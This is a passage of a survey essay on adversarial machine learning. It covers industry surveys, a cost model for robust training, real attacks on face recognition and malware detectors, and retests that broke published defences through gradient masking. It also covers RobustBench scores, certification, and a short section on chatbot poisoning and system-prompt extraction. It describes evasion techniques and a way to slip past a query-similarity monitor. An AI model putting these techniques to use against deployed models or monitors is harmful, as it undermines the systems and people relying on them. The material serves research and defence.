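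The most recent survey is much smaller. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Those educated in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, but an education in machine learning made no significant difference. The sample is too small to tell us much about the industry, though the result fits the 2022 survey, in which concern was also related to what people had learned about attacks.

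### When a robust model is worth its price

If attacks are rare, a company might reasonably decide to live with a model that an expert could fool. In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, tried to work out when that is the right decision. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy it loses when its developers make it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is then cheaper when

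$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, this simplifies to $pA > z$. For example, if an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, a robust replacement is better only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the formula gives a threshold of about 8% of inputs. This is below the 15% calculated earlier because the formula overstates how well the network does under attack. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, which is plausible for a bank, the threshold falls below 0.2%, and the robust model seems well worth using for anyone under regular attack.

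The answer therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Raff and colleagues estimated these values mostly by judgement. They put the share of attacks by people with full knowledge of the model at about zero, because such people usually have easier options. For example, someone who could tamper with a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could probably edit the patient's record instead. Raff and colleagues considered evasion realistic for attackers with less knowledge. They recommend that companies have people check a random sample of predictions, which would at least give an estimate of $p$.

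They also say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, citing Mądry and colleagues. That seems high as a general figure, because running seven attack steps before each weight update multiplies the computation by about eight for a network of the same size.

Raff and colleagues tested their argument on eight reported attacks, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Only one was clearly a crime for profit. Fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have replaced the face check with stronger proof of identity instead of making the classifier more robust. In most of the other cases, researchers had demonstrated the attack, or someone had reported a weakness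 to the company concerned.

The selection was not neutral, because the researchers excluded attacks carried out entirely by hand, the kind other studies find most often. Still, the cases led them to make exceptions. They think robust models deserve priority at banks and other targets where a successful attack pays well, in governments and their suppliers, and at companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. The argument for robust models is also stronger if thieves have already stolen the model or its data, or if customers receive a copy they can take apart.

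They also expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, as companies fix their other weaknesses. For the same reason, the phishing pages support only limited conclusions. Attackers who succeed by blurring a logo have no reason to calculate gradients, but they might start if blurring stopped working.

### Malware, content filters and ad blocking

In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked researchers in 2021, "Do we have real attacks yet?" He judged attacks by whether they needed new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic attacker. An attack on ad blocking met all three conditions.

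Ad blocking resembles the standard game more than most security problems do. A website's owner wants to show a particular advertisement and keep it looking more or less as the advertiser designed it. If the blocker recognises advertisements by their appearance and runs in the reader's browser, the owner can install a copy and privately test changes to the advertisement against it. This ability and the owner's financial motive make the attacker realistic, but they are not evidence that any particular website has evaded a blocker this way.

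Malware authors also have a motive, and they can get the detector because it is sold to home users. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning. People could take the product apart, find text that it associated with harmless programs and add that text to malicious files, which then passed as harmless. The method was much like adding keywords to PDFs in 2013 and the "good word" attacks on spam filters that researchers described in 2005. Of the eight cases, this was the only one in which Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

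The attack still didn't fit the standard research setup, because the attacker could add any amount of text. Carlini pointed out that a malware author may not know which features the detector uses and may get almost no chance to query it. People who want to get an image past a content filter can send a limited number of queries, but they don't know how the site processes images before classifying them. He thought researchers would learn more about the limits of their tools by attacking such systems.

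However, developers cannot always rely on a model's weights staying secret. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that 41% of mobile apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs such an app may be able to extract the weights, which would make a white-box attack practical.

### Attacks on language models

Language models are easier to experiment on than Facebook's filters. Anyone can type whatever they like into a public chatbot and read the reply immediately, without having to preserve a starting image. When Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, users taught it to post abuse within 24 hours. Ordinary people had attacked the bot's training, rather than a finished model, just by talking to it. The incident may explain why so many of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed named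 this kind of attack, known as poisoning, as their greatest concern.

In 2023, people got Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI to reveal their system prompts, the hidden instructions that tell a chatbot how to behave. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what was revealed, including Bing Chat's secret codename, "Sydney", and the rules each company had set for its chatbot. The leaks presumably embarrassed the companies, but they were much less serious than the tax fraud in China.

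The same paper describes more serious weaknesses found by Swept AI, a company that tests such systems for clients. Some AI agents in commercial use would list for a user the other software they could operate and then demonstrate it, and some suppliers' products could leak data. Testers found these weaknesses before any known theft, so they show only that attackers had an opportunity. The claims also come from the company itself, which doesn't name the systems.

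Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's products before outsiders do, had tested more than 100 of them by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). One of its eight lessons was that breaking an AI system doesn't require gradients. That agrees with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers, although professional testers may choose different methods from criminals. Researchers have tested separately how well language-model defences withstand attackers who do use optimisation.

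The public cases are probably not typical of what attackers do. Someone who extracts a chatbot's codename for fun will want to tell people. But *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* notes that many system prompts also contain credentials, such as passwords for other systems, and someone who extracts those has good reason to keep quiet.

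## What happened when published defences were tested again

Papers that propose a defence report how well it performs under the standard rules for attacks, and others can check that figure whether or not real attackers follow those rules. Carlini took part in three large re-evaluations, in 2017, 2018 and 2020, which together broke 30 of the 32 defences tested, though some only partly. These studies are the main evidence for the view that the field failed because of poor methods.

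### Ten detectors

By 2017, several groups had given up on classifying altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the ten detectors in the first seven papers on the subject. They rebuilt seven because the developers had not released their code. They tried three kinds of attacker: one who did not know there was a detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew the training method but had to train a substitute on different data.

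Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. One detector, based on a network's inner layers, caught 99% of images altered with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered images.

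Another detector relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and altered digits that came from a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images, which are almost always blank in the originals but had faint marks after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank border.

Every detector failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Attackers often succeeded with less knowledge. One team trained its network to put altered digits in an extra class, which caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who was unaware of the defence. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. An attacker using a substitute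 network, trained on a separate half of the data, succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network.

The hardest detector to beat switches off random parts of the network, repeats the classification, and rejects images on which the answers vary. It caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack, and they would have reported it as a fairly good detector if they had stopped there. Instead, they worked out that their loss function was badly suited to gradient descent, wrote a different one, and succeeded 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 photographs had to be about five times larger than usual, but people still could not see them.

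### Masked gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. One of these described a way to recognise adversarial examples that was not meant as a defence. Seven of the nine made the same mistake of relying on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partly, under the attack rules stated in each paper.

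A gradient attack uses the gradient of the model's loss to find a small change to the input that causes an error. A defence masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to the attack without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs. This particular attack then can't find them, and the developers mistake its failure for robustness.

One of the ICLR defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, and raising it past 0.7 flips a digit, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow. The developers reported 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at the usual limit on pixel changes. Athalye and colleagues left the network as it was but calculated the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from 0 to 1, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

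The same method works on defences that clean an image with some procedure $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. If nobody can calculate a gradient through $g$, but $g$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can pretend during the gradient calculation that $g$ does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, calculates the gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

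Randomness can also mask a gradient. One defence resized each image and padded its edges at random, so that a gradient calculated for one random version said little about the next. Its developers had dismissed an attack on a larger set of versions as "computationally impossible". But the attacker doesn't need to try every version. The gradient of the average over random transformations $t$ equals the average of the gradients,

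$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

and a modest sample gives a good estimate. This is how labsix had made the turtle that looked like a rifle from many angles. It took the defence from 32.8% accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

The remaining cause was long chains of computation, because a gradient passing back through them can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. One defence of this type fell from 46% to 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another, the one that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

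Developers can look for masked gradients without inventing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make them suspicious:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker without the weights does better than one who has them.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
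- A much larger limit hardly helps the attacker.

The developers' own results for the ones-and-zeros defence had shown one of these signs. When they combined it with adversarial training, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but images made for a different model lowered it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack lowered it to 30%, worse than adversarial training achieves alone. Adversarial training depends on finding damaging examples to learn from, and the masked gradient had prevented the training attack from finding them too.

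### Thirteen more

After 2018, researchers did change how they tested defences. Tramer and colleagues report that hardly any used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the new tests were good enough, they picked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, and one concerned speech recognition instead of images. The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255 unless otherwise noted.

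| Defence | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Many networks whose joint answers form an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another (limit 0.01) | 48% | 0% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing the image, plus adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
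| Mixing the image with others and averaging the answers, on an adversarially trained network | About 57% | 44% |
| A separate adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The team attacked the networks trained to differ mostly by changing the settings of a standard attack. Taking steps three times as large cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps from 10 to 250 cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%, and a different published attack removed the remaining accuracy.

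The error-correcting defence had shown an obvious warning sign. Its developers published a chart showing nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square, so no classifier should do much better than guessing. The developers had taken the chart as evidence that their gradients were sound, because accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger changes.

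Carlini's essay about this work, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), also puts most of the blame on masked gradients, but the detailed results are more varied. Tramer and colleagues thought the developers of the per-class detectors had seemingly done everything right, and they saw no sign of masking. The flaw was in the loss that the developers' attack optimized. To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker has to fool only the detector for that class. The developers' attack used part of its limited change to the input to raise the scores of other detectors, so it could have failed even if it had optimized its loss perfectly.

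The team chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so its 100% success rate doesn't mean that every defence published in those years was broken. But the team reported results for every defence it chose. For twelve of them, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

The defences in the table that kept some accuracy had all used adversarial training, and none clearly improved on it. The mixing defence, for example, scored 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the underlying network without it. Poor testing explains why published scores were too high and why people spent years on ideas that didn't work, but it doesn't explain why the true scores were low, since a more careful test would have exposed a weak defence without making it stronger.

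### Why the mistakes continued

Published defences were still failing when Carlini gave a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, probably in 2024. He ran the published code of a defence that had appeared that year at a top security conference. It classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and when he ran the developers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction raised accuracy, following it in the other should lower it. He changed one character in the code to reverse the sign, and accuracy fell to 5%.

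He said this is a single anecdote, but it shows that the developers and the paper's reviewers had accepted an attack that improved the model's accuracy. He told the same audience that he could test an image defence in two days, and that image classifiers are the part of the field where researchers best know how to evaluate robustness.

A defence can score well in testing because it is good or because the attack was bad. One successful attack shows that a defence is broken, but no number of failed attacks can show that it works, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have tried hard enough. Tramer and colleagues used only known techniques on the thirteen defences, but no single attack would have worked on all of them, and they concluded that this testing cannot be automated.

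Carlini gave three reasons why developers stop testing their defences too early and reviewers don't notice. First, people trained in machine learning find it hard to think like an attacker. Second, there were too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defence papers at a time, so some were bound to go to people who had never evaluated a defence. Third, someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences don't publish negative results. He thought people spent their limited time on work that might get published, and he didn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose.

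### Did the retests favour the attacker?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, criticise the standards that came out of the retests. They argue that researchers let attackers assume almost anything but require defences to be nearly perfect. They say reviewers now suspect every new defence of hiding a flaw and reject papers even when they have no evidence of one. In their view, this gives developers little reason to improve their work and keeps useful but imperfect defences from being published.

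Eykholt and colleagues' example of generous assumptions about attackers is a 2023 paper on hospital staff who look up patient records without permission. The paper's attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the model that flags suspicious lookups and knows all or part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues calculated that even 30% of one week's log would cover about 24,700 lookups, while a doctor who worked every day that week would see about 140 patients. Anyone with that much access would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the model.

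They also tested a type of defence that the usual rules exclude. They put an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network behind a monitor that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to an earlier one. Without the monitor, a gradient attack and an attack that used only the model's answers succeeded in all 100 trials. With it, the gradient attack succeeded undetected 7 times and the other attack 13 times.

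Attackers can get around this monitor by sending unrelated pictures between their real queries. With 35 rounds of unrelated pictures in each gap, the gradient attack succeeded in 25 trials out of 100, and Eykholt and colleagues say that longer gaps bring the success rate close to 100%. But they argue that the extra queries take time and money, and that an attacker who guesses the gap wrongly alerts the defender. Spreading queries over several accounts would also help the attacker, unless the monitor compares queries across all accounts.

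The gradient figures overstate the protection, however, because an attacker who can calculate gradients has the weights and can search for adversarial images on their own computer, where the monitor doesn't run. Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model helps against an image prepared in advance. Their monitor is useful against attackers who have to query a model to learn about it, as most outsiders do with an online service.

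The retests were fair to assume a powerful attacker, because the defences' designers had claimed to withstand one. All thirteen teams whose work Tramer and colleagues tested had claimed white-box robustness, and Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's own rules. The papers' claims were therefore wrong on their own terms. The defences vary in whether they would have been any use against a weaker attacker.

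Some defences failed against attackers who knew very little. Six of the ten detectors from 2017 did much worse than claimed against an attacker who didn't know they existed. So did the detection method from ICLR 2018, which passed 97% of altered images as normal, compared with 98% of untouched ones. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 was so random that it misread an ordinary handwritten digit 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, an attacker could submit the same untouched digit repeatedly and have a 95% chance of causing an error within 29 to 59 tries.

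Other attacks did depend on having the weights. Tramer and colleagues beat the defence that keeps only the strongest signals by averaging 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million gradient calculations per image. An attacker who can run the model on their own computer only needs time to do this, and Athalye and colleagues had argued that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power. Even a crude limit on queries would stop the same attack through an online service. An attack that needed fewer queries might have worked there, but these retests did not show that. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) described it as an open question whether defences that fail against an adaptive attacker with the weights might hold against an adaptive attacker without them.

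The retests give little evidence that good partial defences were neglected. Tramer and colleagues found that most of the thirteen defences they tested did not improve robustness even partially, and several made adversarial training worse. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak detectors and found them not much stronger than the individual detectors. That result doesn't cover query monitors, which watch the attacker's behaviour instead of the image. The best candidate for a neglected partial defence is the 2017 detector that switched off random parts of the network, and Carlini and Wagner called randomness the most promising direction for future work.

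Eykholt and colleagues make a stronger case about what conferences reward, and Carlini had already said something similar. In his 2020 essay, he complained that the only way to get a defence accepted was to claim that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that any paper claiming this was basically wrong. He said he knew of good papers with more limited claims that conferences never accepted.

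## Benchmark scores and the case for steady progress

The retests broke most of the defences they covered, but every field publishes weak work, and a fairer test may be how much its best work has improved. Carlini hears this objection when he describes broken defences, and he answers it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* with a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time.

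### How RobustBench scores a model

Charts like his depend on a shared test, because developers' own figures had proved so unreliable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for which they attack every model themselves, using a program called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each one only on the images that survived the attacks before it:

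1. A gradient attack on the ordinary loss, which adjusts its own step size.
2. The same attack with a loss that stays the same if the network's outputs are all multiplied by a constant.
3. A search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. A search that uses only the network's outputs, and so still works if the gradients are useless.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. Developers don't have to choose settings for AutoAttack, so they can't choose weak ones by accident.

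A uniform test works only on fairly similar models, so Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they process an image. In their experience, such designs usually mask gradients without making the model much more robust. They admit that the rule could bias the leaderboard by excluding good but unusual defences.

RobustBench's maintainers also accept stronger attacks from outsiders and rank models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This has already changed the top of the ranking. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, raised the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the add-on then reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the original score. AutoAttack's automatic warning had not flagged the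 75.28% result as unreliable. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, also slightly below the original network's 42.66%.

A newer add-on needs the same scrutiny. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces a network's final decision rule with one based on distances and reports that this makes several leading models more robust. Wang acknowledges that the design masks gradients and built a special attack to compensate. But he tested his own defence, as did the developers of the thirteen defences broken in 2020.

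### Scores since 2018

The table gives the best CIFAR-10 scores at the usual limit of 8/255, dated by the conference or preprint in which each model appeared.

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| December 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| November 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| July 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

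The 2018 model is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They reported 45.8% accuracy under their own attack, and years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. The July 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026, when the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026.

From spring 2018 to October 2020, the best score rose by about 9 points a year. It then rose by about 2 points a year until July 2024, or by 1.4 points a year if the period is extended to April 2026.

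Points may be the wrong unit, because gains usually get harder as a score approaches its maximum. Another measure is the share of remaining errors that researchers removed each year, which was about 18% up to October 2020 and 7% from then until July 2024. The slowdown is smaller by this measure than in points, but still large.

The comparison depends about as much on where the early period ends as on the choice of scale. The figures above count the October 2020 model as early progress, and it scored more than six points higher than the best model of 2019. If the later period starts in December 2019 instead, researchers removed 9% of the remaining errors a year until July 2024, half the rate of the previous twenty months. They removed a larger share of the remaining errors in this later period (35%) than in those twenty months (28%), but took nearly three times as long.

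Carlini said the chart had made him fairly optimistic in 2020, because progress looked roughly linear. It seemed to point to something like 90% by the time of his talk. He used a logit scale, which plots the logarithm of the odds,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the robust accuracy, so that a straight line can never pass 100%. A line through the first two scores in the table, drawn on that scale, does reach 90% in mid-2024. The actual score was 16 points lower. "We plateaued," he told the audience, and he suggested that the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker knows the whole model and can change any pixel.

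The error under attack fell by about a third between 2020 and 2024, so "plateau" is too strong a word for those years. It fits the period since then, though the leaderboard can't show why progress slowed. Researchers may have reached a limit or stopped trying to beat a CIFAR-10 record.

ImageNet results give some reason to doubt a general plateau. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes, and its usual perturbation limit is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The best leaderboard score was 59.56% in early 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) then reported beating the previous record by 11.4 points under AutoAttack, with a much larger network and a dataset of about a billion images. If the previous record was 59.56%, the new score is about 71%. That is a bigger gain than CIFAR-10 had seen in the three and a half years after October 2020. However, the developers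 measured it themselves, and a single gain doesn't establish a trend.

### A forecast of the ceiling

The July 2024 record came from an attempt to find out why CIFAR-10 was still unsolved. Bartoldson and three colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, considered whether researchers had simply used too little computation. They adversarially trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven versions of image-generating software that differed in quality. They then fitted a formula of the kind that language-model developers use to plan training:

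$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the results, though $B$ and $E$ vary with image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ does not. The formula also predicted the results for two image generators that the team had left out when fitting it.

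When the team converted the loss to accuracy, the curve levelled off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their record-breaking model had used a little over $10^{21}$ operations. They concluded that researchers need more efficient training methods and better network designs, because enlarging the existing networks won't be enough.

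To find the cause of the remaining error, the team examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong. Three team members labelled the images, as did GPT-4, a language model that can process images. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the original class clearly enough to be a fair test. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

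If people classified every other attacked image correctly, the average person would score 90.46% on the whole test, close to the formula's ceiling. Without the 727 unfair images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues call this "an updated, more optimistic view of progress towards human-level robustness." There had been little evidence for the complaint that the standard limit of 8/255 might be too large, but once a network is robust enough, some attacks within that limit do change what the picture shows.

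The match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker support than it looks. The labellers were members of the research team, and the attacks had targeted the network rather than the labellers. Attacks on a more robust network might produce more pictures that mislead people, so the human figure could change as networks improve. The estimate of computing needs also extends the curve almost a billionfold beyond the largest training run. It comes from one family of networks on one dataset, and the team says others need to check whether it holds elsewhere. The ImageNet record came from a different kind of network, so it doesn't test the forecast. On CIFAR-10, no higher score has appeared on the leaderboard since.

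### What robustness costs

Accuracy on clean images is perhaps the best evidence for steady progress. An ordinary network on the same leaderboard gets 94.78% of clean images right and none of the attacked ones. The 2018 model was 7.6 points worse on clean images, while the 2024 model is only 1.1 points worse. If all errors are equally harmful, the 2018 model does less harm than an undefended one only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacked. For the 2024 model, that threshold is about 1.5%.

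That comparison makes the newer model look better than it should, because it is larger than the ordinary network and had hundreds of millions of extra training images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that robustness papers routinely hide the loss of accuracy on clean images by not reporting how well an ordinary model would do. He compared 186 robust models from the leaderboards with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models were on average 12 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. He used a similar design for about half of the models because nobody had published an ordinary model's accuracy with the exact design.

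Measured against the 99.5% model, the 2024 network's threshold is 7%, still half the 2018 figure, even though the 2018 network was compared with a weaker ordinary model. The accuracy loss is larger on ImageNet, where the ten most robust models average 78% on clean images, 13 points below the best ordinary model and 4 to 5 points below the typical one.

Adversarial training has become a better tradeoff for someone securing a real system, provided it stops the attackers that system faces.

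Engineers who worry about accidents have more direct evidence. For *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured whether an attack could find a harmful change and how often random changes of limited size caused errors. In most cases, adversarial training, which uses attacked images, gave better results on both measures than training on randomly changed images, though it somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

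So work on the worst case also improved the average case, which supports Carlini's argument for studying adversaries even when no one is attacking. But the random changes were still small, of the kind the standard game allows.

### Proofs instead of attacks

The leaderboard lists no proven lower bound for the top CIFAR-10 model, which scores 73.71%. Certified defences come with such a bound. The highest-ranked model with a listed proof is a small five-layer network from 2020, in 92nd place. Its developers proved that it classifies 32.24% of test images correctly under any change within 8/255, and it scores 32.64% against AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy must therefore lie between these two figures, a range of less than half a percentage point that an attack alone could not establish.

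The network with the guarantee classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, too few for most products. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to choose between this network and one that is more than twice as accurate under every attack tried so far but could fail against a new one.

Randomised smoothing is a more flexible way to get a proof, because it works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the possible copies stay the same and the vote can't move far. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label has probability at least $p_A$, and every other label has probability at most $p_B$, then no change with a Euclidean length below

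$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Since the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

The formula shows the method's appeal and its limits. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that only two labels get any votes. Certifying a Euclidean length of 0.5, another standard limit on CIFAR-10, requires the winning label to get 97.7% of the votes. But a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.74. Ruling out every change that long would require the losing label to get no more than about two votes in a trillion, which nobody can check by sampling. With $\sigma=1$, 96% of the votes would be enough, but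 the classifier would have to recognise pictures swamped by noise.

Only certification can provide a worst-case guarantee, and it has improved greatly since 2013, when the bound was too loose to use. It still covers only changes of a stated size and kind. Croce and colleagues leave lower bounds out of their rankings because these are often far below the true figure, especially when developers did not train the network for certification.

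### Better tests and a better explanation

Researchers can also make progress by learning to judge their own work. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and others set out shared rules for this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked researchers to state exactly what the attacker may do, to attack their own defences adaptively, and to publish their code so that others could try attacking them too. Carlini later said the advice ranged from high-level philosophy to individual settings.

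The rules didn't prevent the thirteen failures of 2020. Carlini said he had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved. He ended up unsure whether they had, though he saw a good case that testing had improved. He also wrote, "I believe in this research direction."

AutoAttack automated part of the advice. Four entries near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, two of them published at leading conferences, score between 0% and 1.35%, and a developer today could find that out before submitting a paper. For seven of the top ten models, the AutoAttack score equals the lowest known score, and the two differ by more than half a point only for the two MeanSparse models. Some of these scores may match only because nobody has tried an attack tailored to the model.

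By 2020, the leaderboard's maintainers already had to defend their subject. Their website included the question "Why is Lp-robustness still interesting in 2020?" and RobustBench answered it mostly with uses outside security. Robust networks can be easier to interpret, for example, and can adapt better to new tasks. These benefits don't depend on anyone attacking the model, so the criticism that the standard game is unrealistic doesn't apply to them. But Croce and colleagues also reported that robust models tend to be less confident than their accuracy justifies.

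For researchers who wanted to understand neural networks, the main result of the decade is probably an idea Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the shapes people use. An attacker can then replace the faint patterns in a photograph of a cat with those of a dog, without visibly changing the cat.

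"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the tiny changes that fool a network contain real information about the classes. The researchers altered each training photograph slightly so that a network took it for some other class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, most of the resulting dataset looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes, because nothing else in the dataset connected a picture of a cat with the label "dog".

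The idea explains two facts that had seemed unrelated. Adversarial examples carry over between networks because networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns. Robust models lose accuracy on clean images because they stop using some patterns that were useful. But the idea doesn't provide a fix, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists it among several competing explanations and still calls the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious".

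Their own explanation is that a network classifies too wide a range of images as, say, a cat. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network gave "cat" a probability of at least 90%, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the images a network classifies as cats spread through nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

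Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy assigned a narrower range of images to each class. This correlation suggests that the leaderboard tracks a real change in what networks recognise, not just resistance to one set of attacks. Even the most robust networks accepted a vastly wider range than people do. The images began to look to a person like members of their labelled class only for the few classes with the narrowest range.

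## What theory says about how hard the problem is

Carlini wondered whether CIFAR-10 scores had levelled off because the problem was too hard. Theorists have been working on that question since about 2018. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
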